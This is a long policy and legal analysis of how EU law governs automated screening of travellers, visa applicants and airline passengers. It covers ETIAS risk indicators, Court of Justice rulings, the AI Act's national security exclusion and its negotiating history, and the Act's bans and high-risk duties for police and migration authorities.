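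Nobody outside the agencies knows how much they will use software to find the patterns. According to Karaiskou and Vavoula, a non-public 2022 report by eu-LISA, the agency that builds the EU's databases, described how AI tools could search past data for characteristics that risky travellers share. It is unclear whether the screening rules themselves, which only compare a form with a fixed list, count as AI under the AI Act.

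### Warnings before the launch

The guidance board's first note, listed in Frontex's document register as *The risk for discrimination in the context of the ETIAS screening rules*, is about proxies, which are permitted traits that reveal forbidden ones. Statewatch's *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026) describes the board's example of Detroit, where about 80% of the people are African American. An indicator that included residence in Detroit would flag mostly Black people without using race.

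*The ETIAS screening rules* expressly permit nationality and city of residence as indicators, so Statewatch goes too far in describing them as examples of prohibited ones. The board's point is more plausible as a warning that a permitted trait can become unlawful when it reveals ethnicity in practice. Even this would be a serious restriction, because many cities are segregated and many nationalities largely share one ethnic background. It is hard to see how Frontex could use either trait without often breaching the ban.

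In August 2024, a committee of national and EU data protection supervisors had already warned the Commission by letter that the data protection impact assessments were coming very late in the agencies' preparations (European Data Protection Board, *Implementation of the ETIAS*, 2024). Operators should make these studies of a system's risks while they can still change the design. The committee feared that any problems would be found too close to the launch for anyone to do much about them.

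The same letter describes confusion over which data protection law applies. The GDPR, the general data protection law, covers migration authorities, while a separate directive covers police work and leaves more room to restrict people's rights. The European Data Protection Board considers ETIAS a migration system, to which the police directive applies only in very exceptional cases, but it found that national units were unsure. If a unit treats an ordinary application as police work, the applicant may get less information about her file. This could happen without anyone invoking an exemption in the AI Act, because officials would only have to call a migration check a security matter.

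The letter also objects to a draft rule that would let the Screening Board meet without the guidance board. Under the regulation, the guidance board has access to the Screening Board's files, and one guidance board member is invited to the meetings. Five bodies, including the EDPS and the Agency for Fundamental Rights, choose the guidance board's members, so it is the closest thing to an independent check on the indicators before they are used. In closed sessions, only the agencies that set and apply the indicators would discuss them.

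More than a year after the letter, the impact assessment was still missing. On 31 March 2026, Frontex published a report on the preparations from April to September 2025. As Statewatch quotes it, the agency said the risk of not having the assessment and other data protection documents ready had "increased since the previous reporting periods". Frontex blamed legal uncertainty that continued because the Commission had not issued guidance due in 2024. The Commission did not answer when Statewatch asked whether it had since issued the guidance.

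The assessment matters because it is where Frontex should explain how it will detect a discriminatory indicator or a faulty database. Frontex had an obvious interest in blaming the Commission for the delay, but the data protection authorities had described much the same uncertainty in 2024.

The Ligue des droits humains, a human rights group, is challenging the Belgian law that implements ETIAS, and the EU's Court of Justice has to decide a preliminary question about it. The law defines a security risk as a threat to public order, internal security or the international relations of a member state. The group argues that this definition is too vague to satisfy the basic data protection principle that authorities may process personal data only for specified purposes. The ETIAS regulation's definition is almost the same, so a ruling against Belgium could affect ETIAS everywhere.

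ETIAS was due to launch in the last quarter of 2026. In August the EU postponed it without a new date, as Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026) reported. The delay was caused by the Entry/Exit System, not the problems above. That system became fully operational in April 2026 and brought software faults and long queues at major border crossings. The EU wants it to be completely stable before ETIAS starts, according to Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026), and as of mid-October a start before 2027 was unlikely. The Commission told Which? that it had yet to set a date (*European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*).

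The delay gives Frontex time to finish its assessment and the Commission time to issue its guidance. It may also affect which AI Act deadline applies to ETIAS, because the extension to 2030 covers only systems in use before August 2027.

### The same method for visa applicants

People who do need a visa will face similar screening, because the EU has changed the rules of the Visa Information System to add automated database checks and risk indicators for short-stay visas. The indicators leave out education but can include the purpose of the trip, the destination and the country of first entry. An indicator could describe a route as well as a type of person, for example tourists of a certain nationality who say they are going to one country but enter through another.

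Unlike in ETIAS, a consular officer examines every visa application, whether or not there is a hit, and the software never grants a visa by itself. But the visa refusal form is older and vaguer than the ETIAS one. It has 17 boxes, and Karaiskou and Vavoula identify four grounds that could conceal a hit from a risk indicator, such as "reasonable doubts" that the applicant intends to leave. Officials apparently don't have to fill in the section for additional remarks, so an applicant flagged by a profile could receive exactly the same form as one whose bank statement looked forged.

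### Airline passengers and the five-in-six figure

Automated checks on airline passengers provide the best real error figures. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send their booking data, called passenger name records (PNR), to a police unit in each country. The data include names, itineraries, contact details and means of payment. Software compares them with police databases and with preset criteria, such as a combination of route and booking habits that investigators associate with drug couriers. An official must review each match before the police act on it.

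The Ligue des droits humains challenged these checks too, and the Court of Justice ruled on them in June 2022 (case C-817/19). The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly and set strict conditions for the checks.

According to the figure usually reported from the case, officials who reviewed the automated matches in 2018 and 2019 rejected at least five in six. On that figure, at most 17% of the people the software flagged were of interest to the police. Karaiskou and Vavoula also cite the judgment as recognising a high margin of error.

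The software can be right about nearly all passengers even when five in six of its flags are wrong. Suppose it flags six passengers in every thousand and one of them is a correct match. The other five are false alarms, but they make up only about 0.5% of the harmless passengers. Most flags are false alarms because the police want so few passengers. At a large airport, even 0.5% would be thousands of people a week.

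National results can be much worse than five in six. According to German press reports from 2019, Germany's system produced about 94,000 automated matches in roughly its first seven months, and officials confirmed fewer than 300 of them, or about 0.3%. A likely reason is that booking data often lack a date of birth, so the software can't easily tell a wanted person from someone with the same name. The German figures cover an early period, and countries may count matches differently, so these percentages are not a reliable way to rank countries.

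Most errors of this kind are easy to correct if an official has a passport number or a date of birth to compare. ETIAS applicants enter their own passport details, so the database checks should mistake fewer people for someone else. The PNR figures are little help in predicting how well the ETIAS screening rules will work, because rules about types of traveller produce a different kind of error, which identity checks cannot correct.

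### Why the court barred self-learning systems

The court also ruled out using self-learning AI to set the criteria for passenger checks. The directive requires authorities to fix the criteria in advance, whereas a self-learning system could change them, or their weight, without any human decision. The court's second reason was that if nobody can explain why a program flagged a passenger, an official can't properly review the match and the passenger can't challenge the result in court.

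On the second point, according to Karaiskou and Vavoula, the court went further and held that a person must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, though not necessarily what the criteria are, so that she can decide whether to sue. If she does, she and the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, except where state security is at stake. Karaiskou and Vavoula argue that this exception should stay narrow, so that a suspected link to terrorism might justify withholding evidence but a general concern for public security would not. They see a risk that governments will come to treat ETIAS and the visa system as security tools and withhold evidence on that basis.

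How much of this applies to ETIAS is disputed. Statewatch reads the judgment as excluding AI from the identification of risk criteria, which would rule out much of what eu-LISA has described. On a narrower reading, analysts could use machine learning to find a pattern in old data, check it themselves and write it into a fixed rule. The rule would change only if a person decided to change it, and an official could state it in a sentence. The analysts might still be unable to explain why the pattern exists, but that is true of many statistics that people compile by hand. The court was also interpreting the PNR directive, which concerns terrorism and serious crime, whereas ETIAS is a system for managing travel.

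The court based the bar on the PNR directive and fundamental rights, before the AI Act existed, so an exemption in the Act does not remove it. This is some of the best evidence that a use exempt from the AI Act can still be controlled by other law. The court's reasoning about opacity also seems to apply to a large language model that recommends which passengers to stop, even if the model never changes after its release, because officials could not reliably say why it chose them. But a human rights group had to litigate for several years to obtain the ruling, and the checks were running in the meantime.

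### Two visa tools that authorities have already used

In 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper NRC revealed that the Dutch foreign ministry had been profiling short-stay visa applicants since 2015. Its software calculated a risk score from traits that included nationality, sex and age. Applicants with a high score got a more intensive check, while those with a low score could get a faster one. The ministry's own data protection officer had urged it in 2022 to stop because of the danger of unequal treatment, but the ministry kept using the system. It defended the system by saying that officials made the decisions and the score only helped them divide up the work.

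That defence matters because ETIAS relies on it too. It is partly right, since a longer check is not a refusal, but a longer check gives an official more chances to find a reason to refuse. If two applicants have equally patchy bank statements, the one in the intensive track is more likely to have to explain hers. A higher refusal rate among high-scoring applicants could mean that the score was accurate or that it had influenced the officials. To separate the two, the ministry would have had to give some applications to officials who couldn't see the score.

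Outside the EU's visa system, the UK Home Office (the interior ministry) used a "streaming tool" that sorted visa applications into green, amber and red by their supposed risk, with nationality as one of the factors. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, took the Home Office to court with help from the legal campaign group Foxglove, arguing that the tool discriminated unlawfully. The two groups also described a feedback loop like the one in the ETIAS rules, in which past refusals made later applicants of the same nationality look riskier.

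The government withdrew the tool in August 2020. Karaiskou and Vavoula write at one point that it was found to be discriminatory, but by their own account the government gave it up after the legal challenge, so no court ruled on whether it was. They also mention a tool that New Zealand used to choose whom to deport first. The government there halted it in 2018 after evidence emerged that it was targeting Indian students.

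All three cases became public through journalists or campaigners, and none began with a regulator's order. This doesn't prove that regulators would have missed them, since the Dutch officer noticed the problem. The officer could advise the ministry but could not make it stop, and the ETIAS guidance board is in a similar position.

### What nobody has measured

The passenger figures measure how often officials disagreed with the software's matches, not how often the matches were wrong. An official may dismiss a real smuggler or confirm a match that leads nowhere. "Five in six" is therefore a good measure of error only where the reviewer can easily find the right answer, such as when two people share a name.

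Missed threats are much harder to count. When the software finds nothing, nobody reviews the result, so a dangerous passenger whom it cleared goes unnoticed unless police catch him later for some other reason. ETIAS will have the same problem. The Central Unit must publish yearly statistics on automatic approvals, manual reviews, and refusals by country and ground, but these need not include how many refused travellers were harmless or how many approved travellers were dangerous.

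It is also unclear whom screening deters. Supporters can argue that some criminals never apply because they expect to be caught, which would be a benefit that hit rates don't measure. But honest people may also stay away because they have an old conviction or fear that a refusal will count against them later. Because neither group applies, the data can't distinguish between them.

For irregular migration, at least, the EU could learn a good deal about how well its screening rules work, because the Entry/Exit System will show which approved travellers overstay. Frontex could compare travellers whom a rule flagged but officials approved with travellers who had no hit. If the two groups overstayed equally often, the rule would be of doubtful value. The comparison would leave out people whom officials refused, because nobody can observe whether they would have gone home. Frontex could reduce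 that gap by switching off a rule for a random sample of applicants and counting how many overstay, though governments would probably not accept this for suspected terrorists.

Frontex has to evaluate each indicator before and after use. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reports that the guidance board discussed how to do so in April 2026. If the evaluators only count how often officials agree with an indicator, they will learn whether officials trust it but not whether it is accurate, and an indicator that flags the wrong people could pass evaluation for years.

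## Why does the AI Act leave out national security, and where does that exclusion end?

The checks on visa applicants and airline passengers count as migration control or policing, so the AI Act covers any AI in them. If an intelligence service ran a similar program exclusively for national security, the Act would not apply. The provider would not have to test the program, nobody would have to register it, and even the Act's bans would not stop the service from using it.

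The exclusion is in Article 2(3). The marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows that the 2026 amendment left it unchanged. It begins with a general reservation that the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law and may not "affect the competences of the Member States concerning national security". Competences are legal powers, and the EU has only those its treaties give it, so this mostly repeats what the treaties already provide. On its own, the reservation would leave room for argument about how far the exclusion reaches. For example, a company could hardly claim that a duty to test its software interferes with a state's powers merely because a spy agency is among its customers.

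The AI Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far as" someone sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A program that only searches intercepted messages for terrorist plots falls outside the Act. If its maker also sells it to police forces, the maker has to comply with it.

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it also covers private contractors. A software company that builds a program solely for an intelligence service is exempt from the Act's duties for providers, and a private firm that runs the program for the service is exempt from those for deployers.

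Article 2(3) also excludes some systems that stay abroad. A foreign company normally comes under the Act if people in the EU use its system's output, but not if they use that output exclusively for the excluded purposes, for example when an American company analyses satellite pictures on its own servers for a European army.

The national security exclusion refers to AI systems, while the exclusion for scientific research in the same article also names AI models, so lawmakers apparently meant to distinguish between the two. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public would therefore probably keep its duties for that model even if an army used it.

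### When a system has more than one purpose

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, deals with systems that serve several purposes or change purpose. A preamble guides judges in interpreting a law but can't override its articles. The rules work out as follows, with police work as the example of a purpose inside the Act:

| The provider supplies it for | Someone uses it for | Result |
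|---|---|---|
| National security only | National security | The Act does not apply |
| National security only | Police work, even temporarily | The Act applies, and the user must make sure the system complies |
| Police work, or both | Police work | The Act applies to provider and user |
| Police work, or both | National security | The provider must comply, but this use is outside the Act |

A provider therefore can't escape the Act by also selling its product to an intelligence service. But the service itself can use any product on the market, including one built for civilians, without the Act applying to that use.

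Some purposes are hard to classify. During the negotiations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether facial recognition by soldiers on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would count as military. Recital 24 lists humanitarian purposes among those the Act covers but does not mention peacekeeping, which leaves that case open.

### A police tool on loan

Suppose a city police force buys a program that searches recorded camera footage for a face, and uses it to solve burglaries. The Act classifies this as a high-risk system, so both the police and the company that sold it have legal duties.

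The national intelligence service then borrows the program to trace a suspected foreign agent. The Act does not apply to these searches, so the service needs no authorisation under it and doesn't have to follow the company's instructions for use. The service still benefits from the company's testing, because the company had to make the program comply with the Act before selling it to the police. But the company tested it on street-camera footage. The service may run it on blurred drone video, where it could mistake one person for another far more often, and the Act doesn't require anyone to check whether it does.

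The service may also retrain the program to recognise people by the way they walk. The exclusion still applies, because it covers use "with or without modification". If the service then returns the altered program and the police use it to investigate burglaries, the Act applies again and the police must make sure the new version complies. To do that, they would need to know what the service had changed, and the service might well treat that as secret.

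If the police instead ask the service to run a search for a burglar, the purpose is law enforcement and the Act covers the search, even though an intelligence officer carries it out. The answer is less clear when the service is looking for the foreign agent and notices that his driver is a wanted burglar. Recital 24 covers changes in how people use a system, but not what they later do with its results. The police could argue that the search was outside the Act and that they only received a tip. The driver's lawyer could reply that a search producing evidence for a burglary trial does not serve national security "exclusively".

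Terrorism is the hardest case, because a single search may serve both a prosecution and national security. Under the wording of Article 2(3), the Act should apply to such a search. But if the security service repeats the search on the same footage for its own files, the Act does not cover the repeat, and the agencies themselves record which purpose each search served.

Military systems raise the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) consider software built for an army that is later used by military police, in prisons or at riots. In those settings it would probably be a high-risk system and would have to meet all the requirements, but they ask whether anything guarantees that it will.

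### The official reasons

The main legal reason is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security "the sole responsibility" of each member state. Recital 24 of the Act relies on it for both the military and the national security exclusion. For military uses, the recital adds that international law is the more appropriate framework. Constantino and van der Linden are sceptical, because tribunals enforce the laws of war years late, if at all.

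The recital also mentions the "operational needs" of national security work. It doesn't say what these are, but secrecy must be one. If a security service had to register a program that detects coded language in messages, its targets might change their code. This is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a weaker one for having no rules, since the Act already lets police forces register systems in a section closed to the public. Constantino and van der Linden point out that secrecy can also leave a system without proper tests for weaknesses that hackers could exploit.

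The remaining reason is that member states already have their own rules for intelligence work. In the Netherlands, a 2017 law requires the intelligence services to look after the accuracy and completeness of their data and to use trustworthy algorithmic models. Constantino and van der Linden accept that these duties may resemble the AI Act's requirements for accuracy and human oversight, in which case the Act would add little. They doubt this argument works for countries whose intelligence services have a record of questionable practices. The exclusion applies equally where national control is weakest and an EU law would be most useful.

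### What the Court of Justice decided in 2020

In October 2020, the Court of Justice ruled on British, French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies store data about their customers' communications and locations, or pass it to the authorities. The campaign groups Privacy International and La Quadrature du Net were among the challengers. Several governments argued that EU privacy rules could not apply because the laws served national security, which Article 4(2) leaves to the states.

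The court disagreed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) explains that a law forcing companies to keep such data, or to forward them to intelligence agencies, comes under the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications even when its purpose is national security.

The court still left governments considerable room. They may not order companies to store everyone's data as a routine precaution, but a state facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" may do so for a limited time, and may also analyse all users' data automatically. A court or an independent body whose decisions are binding must be able to check that the threat exists and that the safeguards are followed. In *SpaceNet*, a later case about German data storage, the court added that "sufficiently concrete circumstances" must have arisen,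 according to *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026).

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that Article 2(3) departs from these rulings. Vogiatzoglou reads the court as limiting the national security exception to purely governmental activity, so that EU law applies once a state involves private companies. The AI Act makes no such distinction. Vogiatzoglou adds that the court's case law is part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above the Act.

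The argument is plausible but goes further than the rulings require. The privacy directive already imposed duties on telecoms companies, and the court had to decide whether governments could free themselves from it. With the AI Act, the EU's own lawmakers decided not to impose duties in the first place. A ruling that EU law can apply to a security measure doesn't oblige the EU to regulate every such measure. Constantino and van der Linden conclude, more modestly, that the Treaty did not require the exclusion. This weakens the main reason recital 24 gives for the exclusion, since lawmakers could have covered at least some national security uses, but it does not make the exclusion unlawful.

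Scholars had not settled the limits of the 2020 rulings. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, an article about states that buy spyware and data-mining tools from private companies, calls the reach of EU law in this area "unclear and convoluted".

### What a court could still decide

The simplest course for the Court of Justice would be to interpret "national security" in Article 2(3) as strictly as it did in 2020. A government that relied on the exclusion would then have to show a genuine threat that is present or foreseeable. Routine border checks would fail this test, because irregular migration in general is not a concrete threat to the existence or basic institutions of a state. Vogiatzoglou expects that some governments may try to stretch the exclusion to cover border management, and such a ruling would limit those attempts without any change to the Act.

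The test relies on the court's distinction between threats to national security, which are serious and present or foreseeable, and threats to public security, which are general and permanent. Vogiatzoglou objects that a provider can't apply this distinction when it puts a product on the market, because it doesn't know what threats its customers will face.

The court could go further and hold that the Act applies whenever a private contractor takes part. But the words "regardless of the type of entity" leave little room for that reading, so the court would probably have to declare them invalid. Even Prabu and Wisniak, who work for ECNL and want campaigners to bring such cases, treat it as an open question whether rulings about telecoms data extend to AI.

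Or the court could leave Article 2(3) as it is and rely on data protection law. That law has its own national security exclusion, but Vogiatzoglou argues that the law still applies if the data first came from a private company or a police force. On that reading, it would cover the intelligence service's searches in the example above, because the footage came from the police. The service would need a lawful reason to process people's images, but the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would still not apply.

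Governments have cited national security to withhold information about software that has little to do with spying. Spain did so when it refused to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. In 2025, seven years after the first request, the Spanish Supreme Court ordered the government to provide access. Serbia, which is not in the EU, gave the same reason for refusing to show its equality commissioner a social benefits algorithm. Both disputes were about access to information rather than the AI Act.

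In other cases, governments might have invoked national security but did not. France justified the AI cameras at the 2024 Paris Olympics on grounds of public security, which the Act covers. Prabu and Wisniak also report that Hungary used facial recognition against protesters after criminalising participation in Pride events, but had not invoked national security by February 2026. They think Hungary could easily justify such practices that way, but this is a prediction.

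The exclusion may also be less useful to states than it appears. Few intelligence agencies can build all their own AI, and a supplier that also wants to sell to police forces must make a product that complies with the Act. Vogiatzoglou doubts that a separate version for intelligence agencies alone would be profitable, and suggests that the exclusion might serve "more as a power play" than as a rule that states use much. This is plausible for ordinary commercial suppliers, but less so for large defence contractors, which may earn enough from a few state customers. Even if an intelligence service buys a compliant product, it does not have to use it as the Act would require.

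Member states can set their own stricter rules. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), the Slovenian campaign group Danes je nov dan proposes that Slovenia narrowly define when AI is used for national security and clearly separate that use from police work. The group also wants a public register to cover national security systems, though intelligence services would presumably resist their inclusion.

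### How the exclusion got into the Act

Vogiatzoglou sees Article 2(3) as part of a long struggle between governments and the Court of Justice. After the 2020 rulings, member states put almost the same wording into their version of a planned ePrivacy Regulation, which never became law. The AI Act gave them another opportunity to get such wording into law.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The wider exclusion came from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. On 18 November 2022, the governments' ambassadors unanimously approved a common position (Council of the EU, 2022), which ministers were to adopt on 6 December. Futurium's *Council of EU* reports that this text explicitly excluded national security, defence and military purposes. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council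 adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that a number of member states wanted this exclusion.

France pushed hardest for the exclusion, according to Investigate Europe, a journalists' group that analysed more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' closed meetings. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes the French representative at the November 2022 meeting: "The exclusion of security and defence … must be maintained at all costs." Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden later backed France.

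The minutes are good evidence of what each government wanted, but weaker evidence that France caused the outcome. France wanted the exclusion "maintained", so it must already have been in the draft, and all 27 ambassadors approved the text that day. Maggiore and colleagues also write that police could now freely use AI surveillance on political protests if they have national security concerns. This overstates the exclusion, because policing a demonstration is normally a matter of public security, which recital 24 places inside the Act. The danger is that police will wrongly classify such surveillance as national security and nobody will challenge them.

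Police officers also lobbied. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* describes the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior officers, whose AI experts worked to weaken the draft Act. A document that Statewatch obtained credits the group with "important changes in the Council position", including exceptions to the duty to publish which AI systems the police use. The document describes the group's own lobbying, so it may exaggerate the group's success.

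The European Parliament wanted stricter rules. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). According to *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023), Parliament voted to ban live facial recognition in public places altogether and to allow searches of recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval. Parliament also voted to ban emotion recognition by police and border guards, which would have outlawed a system like iBorderCtrl's. It kept the Commission's narrower exclusion for military systems.

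| Issue | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Inside the Act, unless military | Excluded | Inside the Act, unless military | Excluded |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Banned, with exceptions | Banned, with exceptions | Banned | Banned, with exceptions |
| Emotion recognition by police and border guards | High-risk | High-risk | Banned | High-risk |

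In September 2023, during talks between the EU institutions, ECNL warned in EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) that excluding national security would leave "a huge regulatory gap". By then, governments were resisting Parliament's bans. Spain, which chaired the Council, defended software that predicts crime as "an important tool". In late November, Denmark's ambassador said that any ban on emotion recognition had to be proportionate, and the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia also opposed extending bans to the police. Greece demanded an explicit exemption for prisons and border zones from any ban on live biometric surveillance. France and six other countries wanted to let police use live facial recognition for more kinds of crime.

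The final round began on 6 December 2023 and lasted a day and a half. An official who was present told Investigate Europe that the negotiators reached the bans only at six in the morning, after a night of talks. Parliament's side won a requirement that an independent authority approve some police uses, but it lost on national security, which a Parliament source called "one of the toughest" battles.

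The Council had to add the national security exclusion to the Commission's draft. Parliament also failed to get lie detectors banned at borders, but in that case the draft had listed them as high-risk from the start rather than banning them.

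## Which AI Act rules apply to police and migration authorities, and which are relaxed?

A police force or border agency that wants to use an AI system must first check whether Article 5 of the AI Act bans it. If it doesn't, the system may still be listed as high-risk in Annex III, in which case both the agency and the system's provider have many duties. Some of these duties are lighter for the police, and a few for migration authorities.

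The Act's wording leaves many cases open. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give the most detailed official answers but do not bind the courts. According to the privacy software company Secure Privacy, the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

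### Bans and their limits

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits. A program that flagged a man as a likely burglar because of his age, address and debts would break the ban. But the police may use AI to support an officer's assessment if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. *Law Enforcement*, a web page of examples from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, therefore lists a program that scores detained young suspects' risk of reoffending as high-risk rather than banned. This interprets "facts" generously, because no court has yet convicted these suspects.

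The ban also doesn't cover predictions about places. A program that forecasts which streets will have burglaries isn't high-risk either if it profiles nobody, although residents of those streets will presumably face more policing.

The ban on crime prediction has little effect at borders because most screening there is not meant to predict crime. For example, a program that predicts visa overstays does not predict a crime where overstaying is an administrative matter. The European Commission thinks the ban may cover border tools meant to detect "criminal intent" from a person's gaze or speech, but a tool that does not meet every condition for the ban may only be classed as high-risk.

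The ban on social scoring is not much of an obstacle either. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives the example of a program that ranks visa applicants by nationality and similar traits and sends certain groups for intensive checks. The Commission considers such a program high-risk, and would apply the ban only if the ranking amounted to a general score of people's behaviour over time and in different settings. On this view, the AI Act would not have banned the Dutch foreign ministry's visa score.

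The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition covers border guards at work but not the travellers they check. A police force may not use AI to infer its officers' moods, although it may monitor their stress for medical or safety reasons. The force may use AI to analyse a suspect's facial movements during an interrogation for signs of lying, provided that another law permits this and the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

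The ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which includes the digital rights group Access Now, campaigned to ban such tools in migration control. It also wanted to ban the profiling of individual migrants and forecasts that help authorities turn people back. The Commission defends the high-risk approach by arguing that its duties make sure a system works accurately, and that any use must still respect fundamental rights and other laws. Kalodanis, Rizomiliotis and colleagues (2025), in *High-Risk AI Systems*, see significant opportunities for AI lie detection in passenger checks.

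For lie detectors, the Commission's defence is weak, because its own draft refers to "documented risks of inaccuracy and bias". The duties can correct for poor training data, but they don't help if facial expressions don't reveal lies. The draft also concludes that a lie detector does not break the ban on AI that exploits vulnerable people merely by misreading stress or cultural habits, because the ban concerns systems that distort the person's own behaviour. A false reading usually affects only the official's judgement.

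Some bans contain exceptions for the police. Article 5(1)(g) forbids sorting people by their biometric data to infer their race, religion or political opinions, among other traits, but it does not cover categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The exception doesn't mention migration authorities. They may still use a program that infers an asylum seeker's likely country of origin from recorded speech, presumably because country of origin is not among the forbidden inferences. The Commission lists this use as high-risk. The bans that lawmakers added in 2026 also make an exception for the police. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), authorities with the necessary legal powers may still use AI to generate child abuse material when they investigate crimes.

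### Live facial recognition and the passport hall

Where an exception lets police use live facial recognition in public places, prior approval by a judge or independent authority is not the only condition. The text of Article 5, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, adds several others:

- The country must first pass a law that permits such use.
- The force must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system, although in an emergency it may register later.
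- It may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person it is already looking for.
- Nobody may take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely because of the system's output.

The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. Police looking for a particular suspect must ask for approval within 48 hours, but they need no approval for a first attempt to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence.

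Niovi Vavoula, writing on Verfassungsblog, fears that authorities could use the exceptions to justify mass surveillance of migrants, because many countries treat breaches of immigration law as crimes, some people who arrive by sea are victims of trafficking, and unseaworthy boats endanger lives. The first ground is hard to use, because the exception for suspects covers only offences listed in Annex II, such as murder, terrorism and human trafficking, and irregular entry is not listed. Trafficking and danger at sea are more plausible pretexts, but the Act requires a search for specific victims or a specific and imminent threat. Vavoula also argues that a police body should not count as the independent authority that approves each use.

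All these conditions apply only in "publicly accessible spaces", which the Act defines as physical places open to an undetermined number of people, even if they must meet conditions to enter. A football stadium qualifies although spectators need tickets. An airport's passport hall would seem to qualify too, since anyone with a ticket and a passport can enter it.

The Act's preamble nevertheless excludes prisons and border control areas, both of which Greece wanted exempted during the negotiations. The European Commission follows the preamble and considers an airport's common areas publicly accessible, but not the area where officers check passports. At a land border, the ban does not cover the crossing point, but it normally covers the street that leads to it and a nearby forest.

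The preamble gives no reason for the exclusion. One possible reason is that travellers must identify themselves at passport control anyway, so they have little anonymity to lose. But a live camera can compare everyone in the hall with a police watch list, and travellers cannot choose another way in. The exclusion could also be challenged because it appears only in the preamble, while the definition is in an article. For now, the Act would forbid police to use such a camera system to search for a pickpocket in the departure lounge, but not in the passport hall. The system would still be high-risk, and another law would have to allow its use.

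### What the high-risk list covers

Point 6 of Annex III lists the high-risk uses for police, and point 7 lists those for migration, asylum and border control. The examples in this table come from the two AI Act Service Desk pages.

| Point | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6(a) | Risk that someone becomes a victim of crime | A risk score for victims of domestic violence |
| 6(b) | Lie detectors | Analysis of facial movements during an interrogation |
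| 6(c) | Reliability of evidence | A check for signs that someone altered a video |
| 6(d) | Risk of offending or reoffending | A score that informs decisions on parole |
| 6(e) | Profiling in criminal investigations | Flags for possible extremists, based on their online posts |
| 7(a) | Lie detectors | A credibility indicator for an officer who interviews a traveller |
| 7(b) | Security, migration or health risks | A score that helps guards choose travellers for further checks |
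| 7(c) | Asylum, visa and residence applications | A judgement on whether an asylum seeker's story is plausible |
| 7(d) | Detecting, recognising or identifying people | A surveillance tower that alerts patrols to people near the border |

ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 60 High-risk AI systems in migration and asylum* justifies including migration in the high-risk list because accuracy and fairness are particularly important for the rights of the people concerned, including their right to international protection. A system stays on the list even if a human makes the final decision. The Commission reasons that officials may rely too much on the output, so even a system that only advises them can do harm.

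Classification depends on the purpose for which the provider supplies the system. A program that spots boats at sea is high-risk if it directs border patrols to intercept the passengers, but not if it only helps rescuers find people in distress. This distinction can be hard to apply because the same coastguard may do both jobs. The Commission considers a program supplied for both purposes high-risk.

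The classification of software that detects forged documents depends on where it is used, even though an error at a border gate or in a visa application could keep an honest traveller out. The Act excludes the verification of travel documents from point 7(d), so a program that looks for manipulated passport photos at a border gate is not high-risk under that point. If an official uses such a program to examine a visa application, the Commission classifies it under point 7(c).

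The Act's high-risk list does not include forecasts about groups. An authority can therefore use AI to predict how many people will arrive on a certain route without having to meet the high-risk duties, as long as the results do not concern identifiable people. The European Parliament wanted to add these forecasts to the list. Vavoula accepts that they can help authorities prepare reception places, but warns that authorities can also use them to stop people from arriving, for example through pushbacks. The duties for testing individual scores would fit these forecasts badly because they single out nobody, but that doesn't explain why lawmakers set no other duties for them.

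### What a high-risk label requires

Suppose a company builds a program that judges whether asylum seekers' accounts of persecution are plausible. Under Article 9, the company must identify the foreseeable risks, including likely misuse, and reduce them. It must also test the program against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", and the Act largely leaves that judgement to the company.

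Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people on whom officials will use the program, and as free of errors as possible. If the company trained the program mainly on Syrian cases, it could not simply sell it for use on Eritreans. The company must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Since the 2026 amendment, an asylum authority that uses the program may, but does not have to, process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias itself.

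The program must record its operation automatically (Article 12). The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and the company must state the program's accuracy in the instructions for use (Articles 13 and 15). Officials must be able to understand the program's limits, overrule it and stop it, and the design must help them remember that people tend to trust automated results too readily (Article 14).

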